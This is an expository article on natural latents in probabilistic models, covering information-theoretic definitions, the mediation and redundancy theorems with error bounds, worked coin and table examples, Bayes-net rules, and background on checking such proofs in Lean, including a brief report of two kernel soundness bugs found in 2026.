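# Formalizing natural latents: the theorems, their error bounds and their proofs in Lean

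## What is a natural latent, and what does it mean to check a theorem by machine?

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that accounts for everything two or more observed quantities have in common and can be worked out from any one of them. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be measured from either portion. Once the temperature is known, the molecules of one portion give almost no further information about those of the other. The concept comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) uses it to show when two agents can translate between their different internal concepts.

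The August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", announced a proof of one of the theory's central claims. A notice was later added to the post because one step was invalid and could not be repaired. The proof that replaced it in August 2026 is a file of computer code, which a program called Lean has checked step by step. Understanding this history requires some information theory and some idea of what Lean does.

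### Two agents who agree on the data

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that each holds a probability distribution over the world and updates it on evidence. They have come to agree on every prediction about certain quantities X1 and X2, called the observables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which the observables are two runs of a hundred numbers. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large and messy neural network. Although they make the same predictions, Alice's model contains a variable, the bias of the die, with no obvious counterpart in Bob's.

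A latent, written Λ, is a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* formalizes this by taking the distribution P[X] of the observables as fixed. Choosing a latent then means choosing a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], and the two together give the full joint distribution. The choice doesn't affect the predictions about X. This is Quine's old problem that theories can agree on every observation and differ completely in their internal structure.

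According to Wentworth and Lorell, to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, Alice must check in her own model that hers is a natural latent. The guarantee covers any latent Bob might use, provided that it explains all the dependence between X1 and X2. The agents need to agree only about X1 and X2. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, this bears on whether she can find her own concepts inside the system.

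### Measuring information in bits

Real-world variables satisfy such conditions only approximately, so the theory uses a measure from Shannon's information theory to quantify how far they fall short. In the examples below, C is the result of a fair coin toss, and R is a witness's report of that result, which is wrong one time in ten. Logarithms are to base 2.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the average number of bits it takes to specify X. The fair coin has H(C) = 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469.
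- Conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), is the average number of bits still missing for someone who knows X. After the witness's report, H(C|R) = 0.469.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits that X supplies about Y, and equally Y about X. Here I(C;R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.
- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z. If two witnesses make independent mistakes, I(R1;R2) = 0.320, but I(R1;R2|C) = 0.
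- KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is the price in bits of using the distribution Q when P is the true one. A forecaster who gives the fair coin a 90% chance of heads pays 0.737 bits per toss.

None of these quantities can be negative. Conditioning can lower mutual information, as with the two witnesses, or raise it. For example, two independent fair coin flips have zero mutual information, but given whether they match, each flip determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

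### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between X1 and X2, and is then a mediator, if the observables are independent given the latent:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ].

Wentworth and Lorell draw this condition as a Bayes net, a graph with an arrow from Λ to each observable. They define its error as the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the product of factors given by the graph. For two observables, the factor P[Λ] cancels in the ratio of the two distributions, and the error is I(X1;X2|Λ). For n observables, the same calculation gives the sum of the entropies H(Xi|Λ) minus the joint entropy H(X1,...,Xn|Λ).

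Mediation alone is easy to satisfy. The latent Λ = X1 mediates perfectly, because once Λ is known, X1 provides no further information about X2. The definition therefore adds a second condition, redundancy, to exclude surplus information. A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone determines it, meaning that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a redund. Their example is a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the frame is enough to determine the bicycle's colour. The errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the bits of Λ that remain unknown given one observable.

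These entropies are also KL divergences, for the graph Λ ← X1 → Λ, in which Λ appears twice. The two copies always have the same value, so the true probability of a case is P(x1)P(λ|x1), while the graph's factorization gives P(x1)P(λ|x1)². The logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is −log P(λ|x1), whose average is H(Λ|X1). The errors for both conditions are therefore KL divergences, so we can add them.

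Redundancy alone is as easy to satisfy as mediation alone. A constant is a perfect redund, but its error as a mediator is the full mutual information I(X1;X2). A natural latent must contain everything the observables share, even partially, to be a good mediator, and nothing except what each of them has in full to be a good redund. For many pairs of observables, no such variable exists.

With more than two observables, we can use a milder condition called weak redundancy, which requires only that the latent can still be recovered after dropping any one observable. A single roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, but 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly as good an estimate as the full set. Ordinary redundancy suits cases like a bucket of water, where one thermometer anywhere is enough to measure the temperature. For two observables the conditions are the same. Weak redundancy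 covers more cases, but its error bounds grow with the number of observables, so the usual remedy is to group the rolls into two observables, with the first 500 as X1 and the last 500 as X2.

### Deterministic and stochastic latents

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy, exactly or with small error, is a deterministic natural latent. Its three errors are

I(X1;X2|Λ), H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

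This is the definition in the 2025 paper. Wentworth and Lorell had begun with a looser one, in the post *Natural Latents: The Math*, which asks only that the two observables give the same information about the latent, however incomplete that information is. A latent that meets the looser condition and mediates is a stochastic natural latent, with errors

I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2).

The second of these is what X2 adds about Λ for someone who has already seen X1. The definitions differ by a single term, because

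H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X1,X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

The left side is the deterministic error. The right side is the stochastic error plus H(Λ|X1,X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once both observables are known. For the coin and its two witnesses, the equation is 0.469 = 0.258 + 0.211. Since H(Λ|X1,X2) cannot be negative, every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

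The converse fails, because a latent may contain noise. Let Λ be any stochastic natural latent, let N be the results of k fair coin tosses independent of Λ and the observables, and let Λ' be the pair (Λ, N). Conditioning on N changes no probability among the other variables, so I(X1;X2|Λ') = I(X1;X2|Λ) and I(Λ';X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1). All three stochastic errors are unchanged. But H(Λ'|X1) = H(Λ|X1) + k, since X1 carries no information about the tosses. With k = 1,000, the new latent has the same stochastic errors as the old one but a deterministic error of at least 1,000 bits.

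A latent can contain such noise without anyone adding it. Let X1 and X2 be two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let Λ be the bias to twenty binary digits. The batches are independent given the exact bias, and very nearly independent given Λ. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the second batch adds half a bit of information about Λ to what the first provides, while the batches share just under 4 bits. Λ is therefore a fairly good stochastic natural latent. But its deterministic error is about 15.6 bits, because a thousand tosses determine the first few digits and give almost no information about the rest. Dropping the late digits reduces this error, but dropping too many spoils mediation, since the batches then share information that the rounded bias lacks.

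A reader of the 2025 proof offered a more everyday example. Room temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the two are independent. Once we know whether the mirror is fogged, knowing whether the person has goose pimples adds little information about the temperature, but neither determines the exact temperature. The deterministic latent here would be a coarser variable that records only whether the temperature is above or below a threshold. Another reader pointed out that this works only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

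A latent can also fail by being too precise. *Natural Latents: The Math* considers replacing the bias of a die with the observed frequencies over all the rolls, but these are not a natural latent of either kind. Anyone who knows the exact totals and all the rolls but one can find the missing roll by subtraction, so conditioning on the last digits of the frequencies makes the rolls dependent. In the two-batch coin example, the total number of heads has a stochastic error of about 6 bits, twelve times that of the bias.

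The proof that every good stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good failed in 2025. The claim is true when the errors are exactly zero, and a table is enough to show why.

### The exact case

Let X1 take the values a, b, c, d and X2 the values p, q, r, s, with these joint probabilities:

| | p | q | r | s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
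| b | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The non-zero cells form two blocks, with total probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Inside each block the observables are independent. In the upper block, for example, a and b are equally likely in either column, and q is twice as likely as p in either row. Let Λ be the label of the block, "upper" or "lower". The row alone determines the block, and so does the column alone, so both redundancy errors are zero. The mediation error is also zero because the observables are independent inside each block. The label's entropy is 0.971 bits, which equals the mutual information between X1 and X2.

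Every exact deterministic natural latent has this form. Redundancy gives f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint between the observables. If we sort the rows of the table by the value of f1 and the columns by the value of f2, any cell where the two values differ has probability zero, so the non-zero cells fall into blocks, one for each value of Λ. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the rows and columns can be reordered so that the non-zero cells fall into blocks with this property. If X1 and X2 are independent, the whole table is one block and the latent is a constant. At the other extreme, when X2 is a copy of X1, each block is a single cell and the latent is X1.

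An exact stochastic natural latent is an exact deterministic one plus noise. If I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are both zero, then P[Λ|x1,x2] equals both P[Λ|x1] and P[Λ|x2] in every cell (x1,x2) of non-zero probability. Two such cells in the same row or column therefore give the same distribution over Λ. It follows that the distribution is constant across any cluster of cells connected through shared rows and columns, so Λ is independent of the observables given the cluster. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given Λ. Since each observable reveals the cluster, they would still be dependent if Λ left any doubt about it. Hence Λ determines the cluster, and the observables are independent within it. The cluster label is therefore a deterministic natural latent with zero error.

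The argument depends entirely on the zeros in the table. If a probability of 0.01 moves from the cell (a, q) to the cell (a, r), row a has cells in both blocks. All the cells are then connected, so the only exact redund is a constant and there is no longer an exact natural latent. Yet little has changed in substance. Let Λ be the block to which the row originally belonged. Its mediation error is 0.010 bits, X1 still determines it, and H(Λ|X2) is 0.058 bits. The argument by connected cells doesn't help here, because it treats a moved probability of one in a hundred the same as one in a billion. The general theorem needs a different method, which is the difficult part.

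### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, together with the software that checks them. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the history in the Lean manual. Lean is based on dependent type theory, a logic in which a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type. People seldom write these expressions by hand and instead use tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases" that build the expression for them. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished expression. As the introduction to the Lean manual explains, a faulty tactic doesn't make the system unsound, because the kernel still has to check whatever the tactic produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person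 or a language model wrote the proof.

Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its main library of mathematics. *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025) reports that this community project passed two million lines of code on 28 October 2025. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. Large projects often also work from a blueprint, an ordinary mathematical text that splits a long proof into small lemmas, links each to its counterpart in the code, and charts which depend on which. Contributors use the blueprint to see what is left to do, but Lean does not check its prose.

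They also use a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet:

```lean
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

The statement is between the colon and the ":=", and the proof comes after. Lean compiles both lines because it turns "sorry" into an axiom that can prove any statement, but it gives a warning at the second. A theorem can therefore look finished even if a lemma it depends on, even indirectly, has no proof. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and if "sorryAx" is in the list, the proof is incomplete. The Lean guide to validating proofs treats three axioms as standard: propext (equivalent propositions are equal), Classical.choice (one may pick an element from any non-empty type) and Quot.sound (related elements become equal in a quotient).

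If a proof compiles without "sorry", the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports, provided Lean's kernel is correct. Compiling doesn't show that the definitions mean what their author intended. Two kernel bugs came to light in July 2026. Lean (2026), in the notes to a release of 22 July, describes one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account that the file exploited a second bug, which Kiran Gopinathan reduced to a short proof of "False" on 28 July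 and which the developers fixed within an hour of his report.

The second bug was more serious because it also defeated comparator, the tool the guide recommends for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Comparator builds a submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly the statement in a separate target file, but it cannot catch an error in the kernel itself. A second checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but according to the notes to the fix (Lean, 2026), one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar had shown. The first and second bugs both had to be exploited deliberately, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to have triggered either. Even so, the strictest level of checking in the newer edition of the Lean guide includes external checkers alongside comparator.

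## When must one agent's latent be a function of another's?

The basic theorem about natural latents is that if one latent, Λ, mediates between the observables, and another latent, Λ', is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ'. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund" (Theorem 1 of the September 2025 paper), and it is short enough to check by hand. Alice's guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's follows almost immediately.

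The reason is easiest to see with two observables. Given Λ, X1 carries no further information about X2. But X1 and X2 each determine Λ'. If Λ' were still uncertain given Λ, learning X1 would remove that uncertainty and so give information about X2. This is a contradiction, so Λ must determine Λ'.

### The proof for two observables

With errors included, the theorem is an inequality between entropies:

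H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

The left side is the number of bits of Λ' that remain unknown once Λ is known. The right side contains the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ'. If all three errors are zero, Λ' is a function of Λ.

The proof uses the chain rule, which splits the information about a pair into the information about one member and what the other adds. It also uses the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative, so extra knowledge never increases entropy on average.

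We begin by splitting the uncertainty about Λ' into the part that X1 removes and the part that it leaves:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(X1;Λ'|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ'|X1), because dropping Λ from the condition cannot lower the entropy. That accounts for one redundancy error.

It remains to bound I(X1;Λ'|Λ). X1 gives at least as much information about the pair (X2,Λ') as about Λ' alone, so

I(X1;Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2,Λ'|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;Λ'|Λ,X2).

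Here I(X1;X2|Λ) is the mediation error. The other term is at most H(Λ'|Λ,X2), since learning X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ' than remains once Λ and X2 are known. H(Λ'|Λ,X2) is at most H(Λ'|X2), and adding the mediation error to this bound gives the inequality.

If we keep the terms that the proof throws away, we find exactly how much room the bound leaves. The right side exceeds the left by

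I(Λ;Λ'|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') + H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2).

All four terms can be zero at once, so the bound is sometimes exact. It can also be exact when the errors are not all zero. Let X1, X2 and Λ' all be the result of the same fair coin toss, and let Λ be a constant. Both sides then equal one bit, and the right side is entirely mediation error. Now let X1 and X2 be independent tosses, keep Λ constant, and let Λ' equal X1. Both sides are again one bit, but the right side is entirely H(Λ'|X2). The case of H(Λ'|X1) follows by symmetry, so none of the three errors can be given a coefficient below one. The second example also shows why redundancy requires more than one observable. X1 determines Λ' and the constant mediates perfectly, yet the constant gives no information about Λ'.

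### The same proof with diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating Bayes nets, using what they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose X determines Y to within ε bits, and some diagram that contains X holds to within ε' bits. Then the diagram still holds to within ε + ε' bits after another copy of Y is attached as a child of X. The added error is I(Y;Z|X), where Z stands for all the other variables, and it is at most H(Y|X).

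To prove Theorem 1, start from the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 and hang a copy of Λ' on each end:

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'.

The lemma bounds the error of this chain by the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Every path between the copies of Λ' runs through Λ, so dropping X1 and X2 leaves the diagram Λ' ← Λ → Λ'. Dropping variables cannot increase a KL divergence, and the error of the short diagram is H(Λ'|Λ), so we get the same inequality as before.

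The paper states the total as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red bounds each redundancy error. This is a little looser than the version with separate terms when one observable determines Λ' better than the other does.

A reader of the paper posted a three-line proof on the forum LessWrong that uses entropies instead of diagrams, much as above. It applies to any two groups of observables, A and B, that share no members. For example, A and B can be the two halves of a long run of die rolls, in which case each half must determine Alice's latent and Bob's latent must mediate between the halves. With many observables, Alice can pick whichever pair of groups gives the smallest errors. The reader thought the algebra was more succinct and the diagrams were better suited to work on causal structures, which seems fair.

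### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it in both roles. Because it is a redund, every other mediator determines it, so it is the minimal mediator and contains no information that any other mediator lacks. Because it is a mediator, it determines every other redund, so it is the maximal redund. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

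In the two-block table from the previous section, the natural latent is the block label, which has 0.971 bits of entropy. The row X1 (1.895 bits) and the column X2 (1.922 bits) are also mediators, and each determines the block label. Apart from relabellings, the only redunds are the block label and a constant. Any exact deterministic natural latent for this table is the block label, up to relabelling.

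In the approximate case we can apply the inequality in both directions and add the results. For two natural latents Λ and Λ',

H(Λ'|Λ) + H(Λ|Λ') ≤ the sum of all six errors,

three for each latent. If each latent's errors add up to 0.05 bits, then the bits of Λ' missing from Λ and the bits of Λ missing from Λ' together come to at most 0.1.

Wentworth and Lorell use these corollaries to suggest, as an intuition, that different systems might settle on the same concept independently. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the minimal mediator, and a system whose conclusions must survive the loss of any single input has reason to track the maximal redund. Where a natural latent exists, both constraints favor it. However, neither corollary proves which variables an optimized system will represent, and a system with more bandwidth than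 it needs could keep a much larger mediator.

### Guaranteed translation

In Theorem 2, Alice and Bob agree on the distribution P[X1,X2], and each has a latent (ΛA for Alice, ΛB for Bob) that mediates between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model. Alice's latent is then a function of every such latent Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction is the minimality just described. With errors, it becomes

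H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2).

Alice can calculate the last two terms in her own model. Bob's latent enters only through its mediation error, so she does not have to know the latent itself.

For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob may use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 always mediates between X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X1. By the same argument, it must be a function of X2. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. Her latent also mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

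The argument also works when the guarantee is approximate. Suppose Alice wants H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ δ for every exact mediator ΛB. Taking ΛB = X1 and then ΛB = X2 shows that both of her redundancy errors must be at most δ. Conversely, if both errors are at most δ, then H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ 2δ for every exact mediator. The largest value of H(ΛA|ΛB) over all of Bob's exact mediators therefore lies between the larger of Alice's two redundancy errors and their sum. This means the larger error measures how translatable her latent is to within a factor of two.

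An earlier post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, gives a version of this argument for several observables, in which Bob's latent is all of them except one. This forces Alice's latent to satisfy only weak redundancy. The post calls the conditions almost sufficient because, in the stochastic form it used, they guarantee only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, which may involve extra randomness. For deterministic latents, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

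The necessity half depends on the words "every latent that Bob might use". Suppose that Alice and Bob both record the bias from the previous section's two batches of coin tosses to twenty binary digits. They can translate perfectly, even though Alice's redundancy error is about 15.6 bits. But if Bob instead used the first batch of tosses as his latent, he could not supply Alice's last digits, so she has no guarantee of translation for every latent he might use.

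The conditions are necessary only if Bob can be any member of a very wide class, which includes arguably perverse cases like this one, where he explains the second batch by memorizing the first. If Alice knew that Bob compresses his data, or that his latents have some particular form, weaker conditions might be enough to give her a guarantee. Theorem 2 does not exclude this, since Wentworth and Lorell claim that their conditions are the most general ones only "absent further constraints". The conditions are still sufficient for any narrower class of Bobs, and sufficiency is what someone who wants to translate would use.

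The inequality for H(ΛA|ΛB) contains no mediation error for Alice's latent, so her latent only needs to satisfy redundancy for the translation to work. A constant is a function of any latent, so we cannot derive Alice's mediation from the guarantee, and the theorem has to assume it. Mediation makes her latent worth translating because it means the latent accounts for all the dependence between the observables.

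Wentworth and Lorell suggest that Alice could be a scientist and Bob a later theory in her field. If her theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the later theory has latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then her natural latents over them must be functions of the new ones. They compare this to the way general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. A scientist could in principle check the condition without knowing anything about the future theory except that it meets these two requirements.

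### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example using the median of each of the two batches of 1,000 coin flips from the previous section. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the median is the majority result. The paper's code treats a tie as a majority for heads.

Let X1 and X2 be the two batches, Λ the bias, and Λ' the median of the first batch. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) = 0. The only error is H(Λ'|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median that remains after seeing only the second batch.

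To calculate it, let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches and n = 1,000. With a uniform prior, N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. Given N2, the distribution of N1 is

P[N1|N2] = (n+1)/(2n+1) · (n choose N1) · (n choose N2) / (2n choose N1+N2).

Summing over N1 from 500 upwards gives the probability that heads had the majority in the first batch. We use this probability to calculate the entropy of the median for each value of N2, then average over all 1,001 values. The entropy is almost a full bit after 500 heads in the second batch, about 0.7 bits after 520, about 0.09 after 550, and practically zero after 600. Most values of N2 are far from 500, so the average is small. The script in the paper gives 0.058 bits.

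Wentworth and Lorell confirm the size of this number with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±0.03. The majority is uncertain only if the bias is that close to one half. This has a prior probability of about 0.06, and in that case the uncertainty is about one bit.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem as stated bounds the entropy of the median given the bias by about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, which the paper leaves as an exercise, tightens the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.041 bits, by a normal approximation. Because the median is a function of X1, three of the four leftover terms in the proof are zero. The fourth, I(Λ;Λ'|X2), accounts for the 0.017-bit gap between the tighter bound and the actual value. It is the information the exact bias gives about the first batch's majority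 once the second batch is known.

The median is a good redund but not a natural latent. It accounts for only 0.94 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share, so its mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The bias nearly determines the median, but knowing the median leaves the bias mostly uncertain. If Alice only wants to know which side the first batch favoured, she can find out from any latent that fully mediates between the batches, with at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty left.

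### When the latents contain noise

Alice's model specifies how her latent relates to the observables, and Bob's model does the same for his, but neither specifies how the two latents relate to each other. For deterministic latents, the bound still holds for every joint distribution that fits both models, because each term on the right of the inequality involves only one latent.

Stochastic latents need another assumption. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell require the two latents to be independent given the observables, so that they are related only through X1 and X2. In symbols, I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2) = 0. The reader who posted the three-line proof also treated this case, for any number of observables. For two, the result is

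I(X1,X2;Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X2|X1) + I(Λ';X1|X2).

The right side consists of the mediation error of Λ and the stochastic redundancy errors of Λ'. The left side is the information that Λ' still provides about the observables for someone who knows Λ. By the chain rule, it equals I(X1;Λ'|Λ) + I(X2;Λ'|Λ,X1). The new assumption is what allows us to drop Λ from the condition in the second term:

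I(X2;Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ I(X2,Λ;Λ'|X1) = I(X2;Λ'|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2),

where the last term is zero. As in the deterministic proof, I(X1;Λ'|Λ) is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X1;Λ'|Λ,X2), and dropping Λ from this last condition in the same way completes the argument. If the latents are only nearly independent given the observables, the bound grows by twice I(Λ;Λ'|X1,X2).

The result is false without the assumption. Let X1, X2 and Alice's latent be independent fair coins, and let Bob's latent record whether Alice's coin matches X1. Taken alone, Bob's latent is also independent of X1 and X2, so each latent is a perfect stochastic natural latent. But the two latents together determine X1. Given Bob's latent, Alice's therefore provides a full bit of information about the observables, even though all three errors on the right side are zero.

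Alice can always make the assumption true by replacing her latent with a sample from P[ΛA|X] drawn with new random bits, as Wentworth and Lorell have her do. The replacement has the same joint distribution with the observables as the original, and it is related to Bob's latent only through the observables. If her latent is a function of the observables, the assumption already holds.

The conclusion for stochastic latents is weaker than in the deterministic case. Once Bob has his own latent, Alice's gives him no more information about the observables, but he cannot necessarily recover its value. He can only generate a variable that relates to the observables in the same way. If Alice's latent is a coin's bias to twenty digits, Bob may be able to generate suitable values for the last digits, but he cannot recover hers. Likewise, two stochastic natural latents are equivalent only in what they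 imply about the observables.

The September paper avoids both the assumption and the weaker conclusion by requiring deterministic latents, so it covers fewer latents. About two weeks earlier, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had seemed to show that this restriction loses little generality, but its proof failed. Theorems 1 and 2 do not use that result, so they still hold, but how many interesting cases they cover is again an open question.

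### Agreeing on predictions

Alice calculates her redundancy errors from her own distribution over the observables, and Bob calculates his mediation error from his. We can combine these errors in one inequality only if the two distributions are the same. Even a slight difference between them can make the translation fail. Wentworth's earlier post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) discusses this problem. A mixture here is a distribution that follows one pattern most of the time and another occasionally.

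For example, suppose X1 and X2 are strings of 10,000 bits each. Bob considers them independent and completely random. Alice agrees, except that she gives a 1% chance to X2 being a copy of X1. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.01, and if Bob is right, Alice's expected log loss is only 0.0145 bits higher than his. Let Alice's latent be the copied string if there was a copy, and "none" otherwise. In her model it mediates perfectly and has redundancy errors of 0.081 bits each, so it is a good natural latent. Bob's latent is a constant, which mediates perfectly in his model. But Alice's latent has an entropy of about 100 bits, and Bob's constant gives no information about it.

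Theorem 1 still holds in this example. Under Alice's distribution, Bob's constant latent has a mediation error of 99.9 bits, so the inequality permits a loss of 100 bits. Alice could protect herself by evaluating Bob's latent under her own distribution, but she would need to know what his latent is, and Theorem 2 was attractive because it didn't require that.

### Agreeing on the observables

The agents must also divide the data the same way. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on some division into X1 and X2, and usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. The theorems apply to any division but give no method for choosing one.

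Suppose a room has a thermometer and a barometer on its left side and another pair on its right, all accurate. Temperature and pressure are independent, and each is high or low with equal probability. Alice takes the left pair as X1 and the right pair as X2. Her natural latent is the combination of temperature and pressure, which has two bits. Bob takes the two thermometers as X1 and the two barometers as X2. These are independent, so a constant is a perfect natural latent for him. The agents assign the same probability to every set of readings, but Bob's latent contains neither of the bits in Alice's.

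Bob's latent only has to mediate between the parts Alice chose, whatever her reasons for choosing them. If all four readings are mutually independent given his latent, it mediates under every grouping, so Alice's guarantee holds whichever one she chooses. The assumption is therefore more likely to hold if Bob's model is detailed.

### When no natural latent exists

Both theorems are conditional on Alice having a natural latent, and often there is none to have. The coin and its two witnesses from the previous section are an example. All four combinations of reports R1 and R2 have positive probability, so the only exact redund is a constant, and a constant does not mediate. The obvious approximate candidates do badly too:

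| Latent | Mediation error | H(Λ given R1) | H(Λ given R2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| The first report, R1 | 0 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| The coin itself | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.938 |

If Alice's latent is the coin and Bob's is the first report, both are perfect mediators, but Bob's latent still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The constant latent in the first row is also a useful benchmark, because a latent is interesting only if its errors total much less than the constant's.

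Wentworth and Lorell describe a broad class of processes in which they expect good natural latents. In a Markov chain, each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. If, after many steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest depends very little on where it began, the conserved component should be an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states. For example, consider a gas molecule in one of two sealed rooms. After an hour, its position within the room is unpredictable, but it is still in the same room, so the room is what its initial and final positions have in common. If the wall between the rooms has a small leak, the room is still a good latent after an hour but becomes a poor one by the end of a year.

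How much of the world has this structure is an empirical question. One reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* expects natural latents to be common wherever a model compresses highly redundant observations. This is plausible for gases and repeated coin tosses, but the witnesses show that observables can share a lot of information without a good candidate for a common latent.

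## How do approximation errors add up, and what does a small error guarantee?

The approximate theorems about natural latents are useful only if small errors in the assumptions lead to small errors in the conclusion, and if a conclusion with a small error still guarantees something that matters to a person relying on it.

### Diagrams as equations

People normally use a Bayes net to define a distribution, by choosing the arrows, supplying a conditional probability for each variable given its parents, and multiplying. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) instead starts from an existing distribution P and treats each diagram as a claim that P equals the product of the factors P[Xi | parents of Xi]. An arrow allows a dependence but doesn't require one, so independent variables satisfy every diagram over them.

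As before, the error is the KL divergence from P to this product. If we list the variables so that no arrow points from a later one to an earlier one, the chain rule splits the error into one term per variable:

error = Σ I(Xi; earlier variables | parents of Xi).

Each term is the information that the earlier variables give about Xi beyond what its parents give. The formula gives both errors from the first section. For X1 ← Λ → X2, only the last variable contributes, and its term is I(X1;X2|Λ). For Y ← X → Y, only the second copy of Y contributes, and its term is I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X).

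### The rules and what they cost

A diagrammatic proof combines diagrams that P satisfies to derive a new one. Each rule comes with a bound on the error of the result:

| Rule | What it allows | Error of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rooting | Start a Markov chain from any of its variables, e.g. replace A → B → C with A ← B → C | Unchanged |
| Bookkeeping | Replace a diagram with any diagram it implies, e.g. add an arrow | No larger |
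| Joint independence | Treat n variables as jointly independent if each is independent of all the others together | At most the sum of the n errors |
| Frankenstein | Take each variable's incoming arrows from any one of several diagrams, if one ordering suits them all | At most the sum of the diagrams' errors |
| Factorization transfer | Apply to P a diagram that another distribution Q satisfies exactly | At most D(P‖Q) |
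| Stitching | Join a diagram over X and Y to one over Y and Z, if Y mediates between X and Z | At most the sum of the three errors |
| Dangly bit | Attach another copy of Y to X | Grows by at most H(Y given X) |

Stitching also requires an ordering that suits both diagrams, and no variable in Y may have parents in both X and Z.

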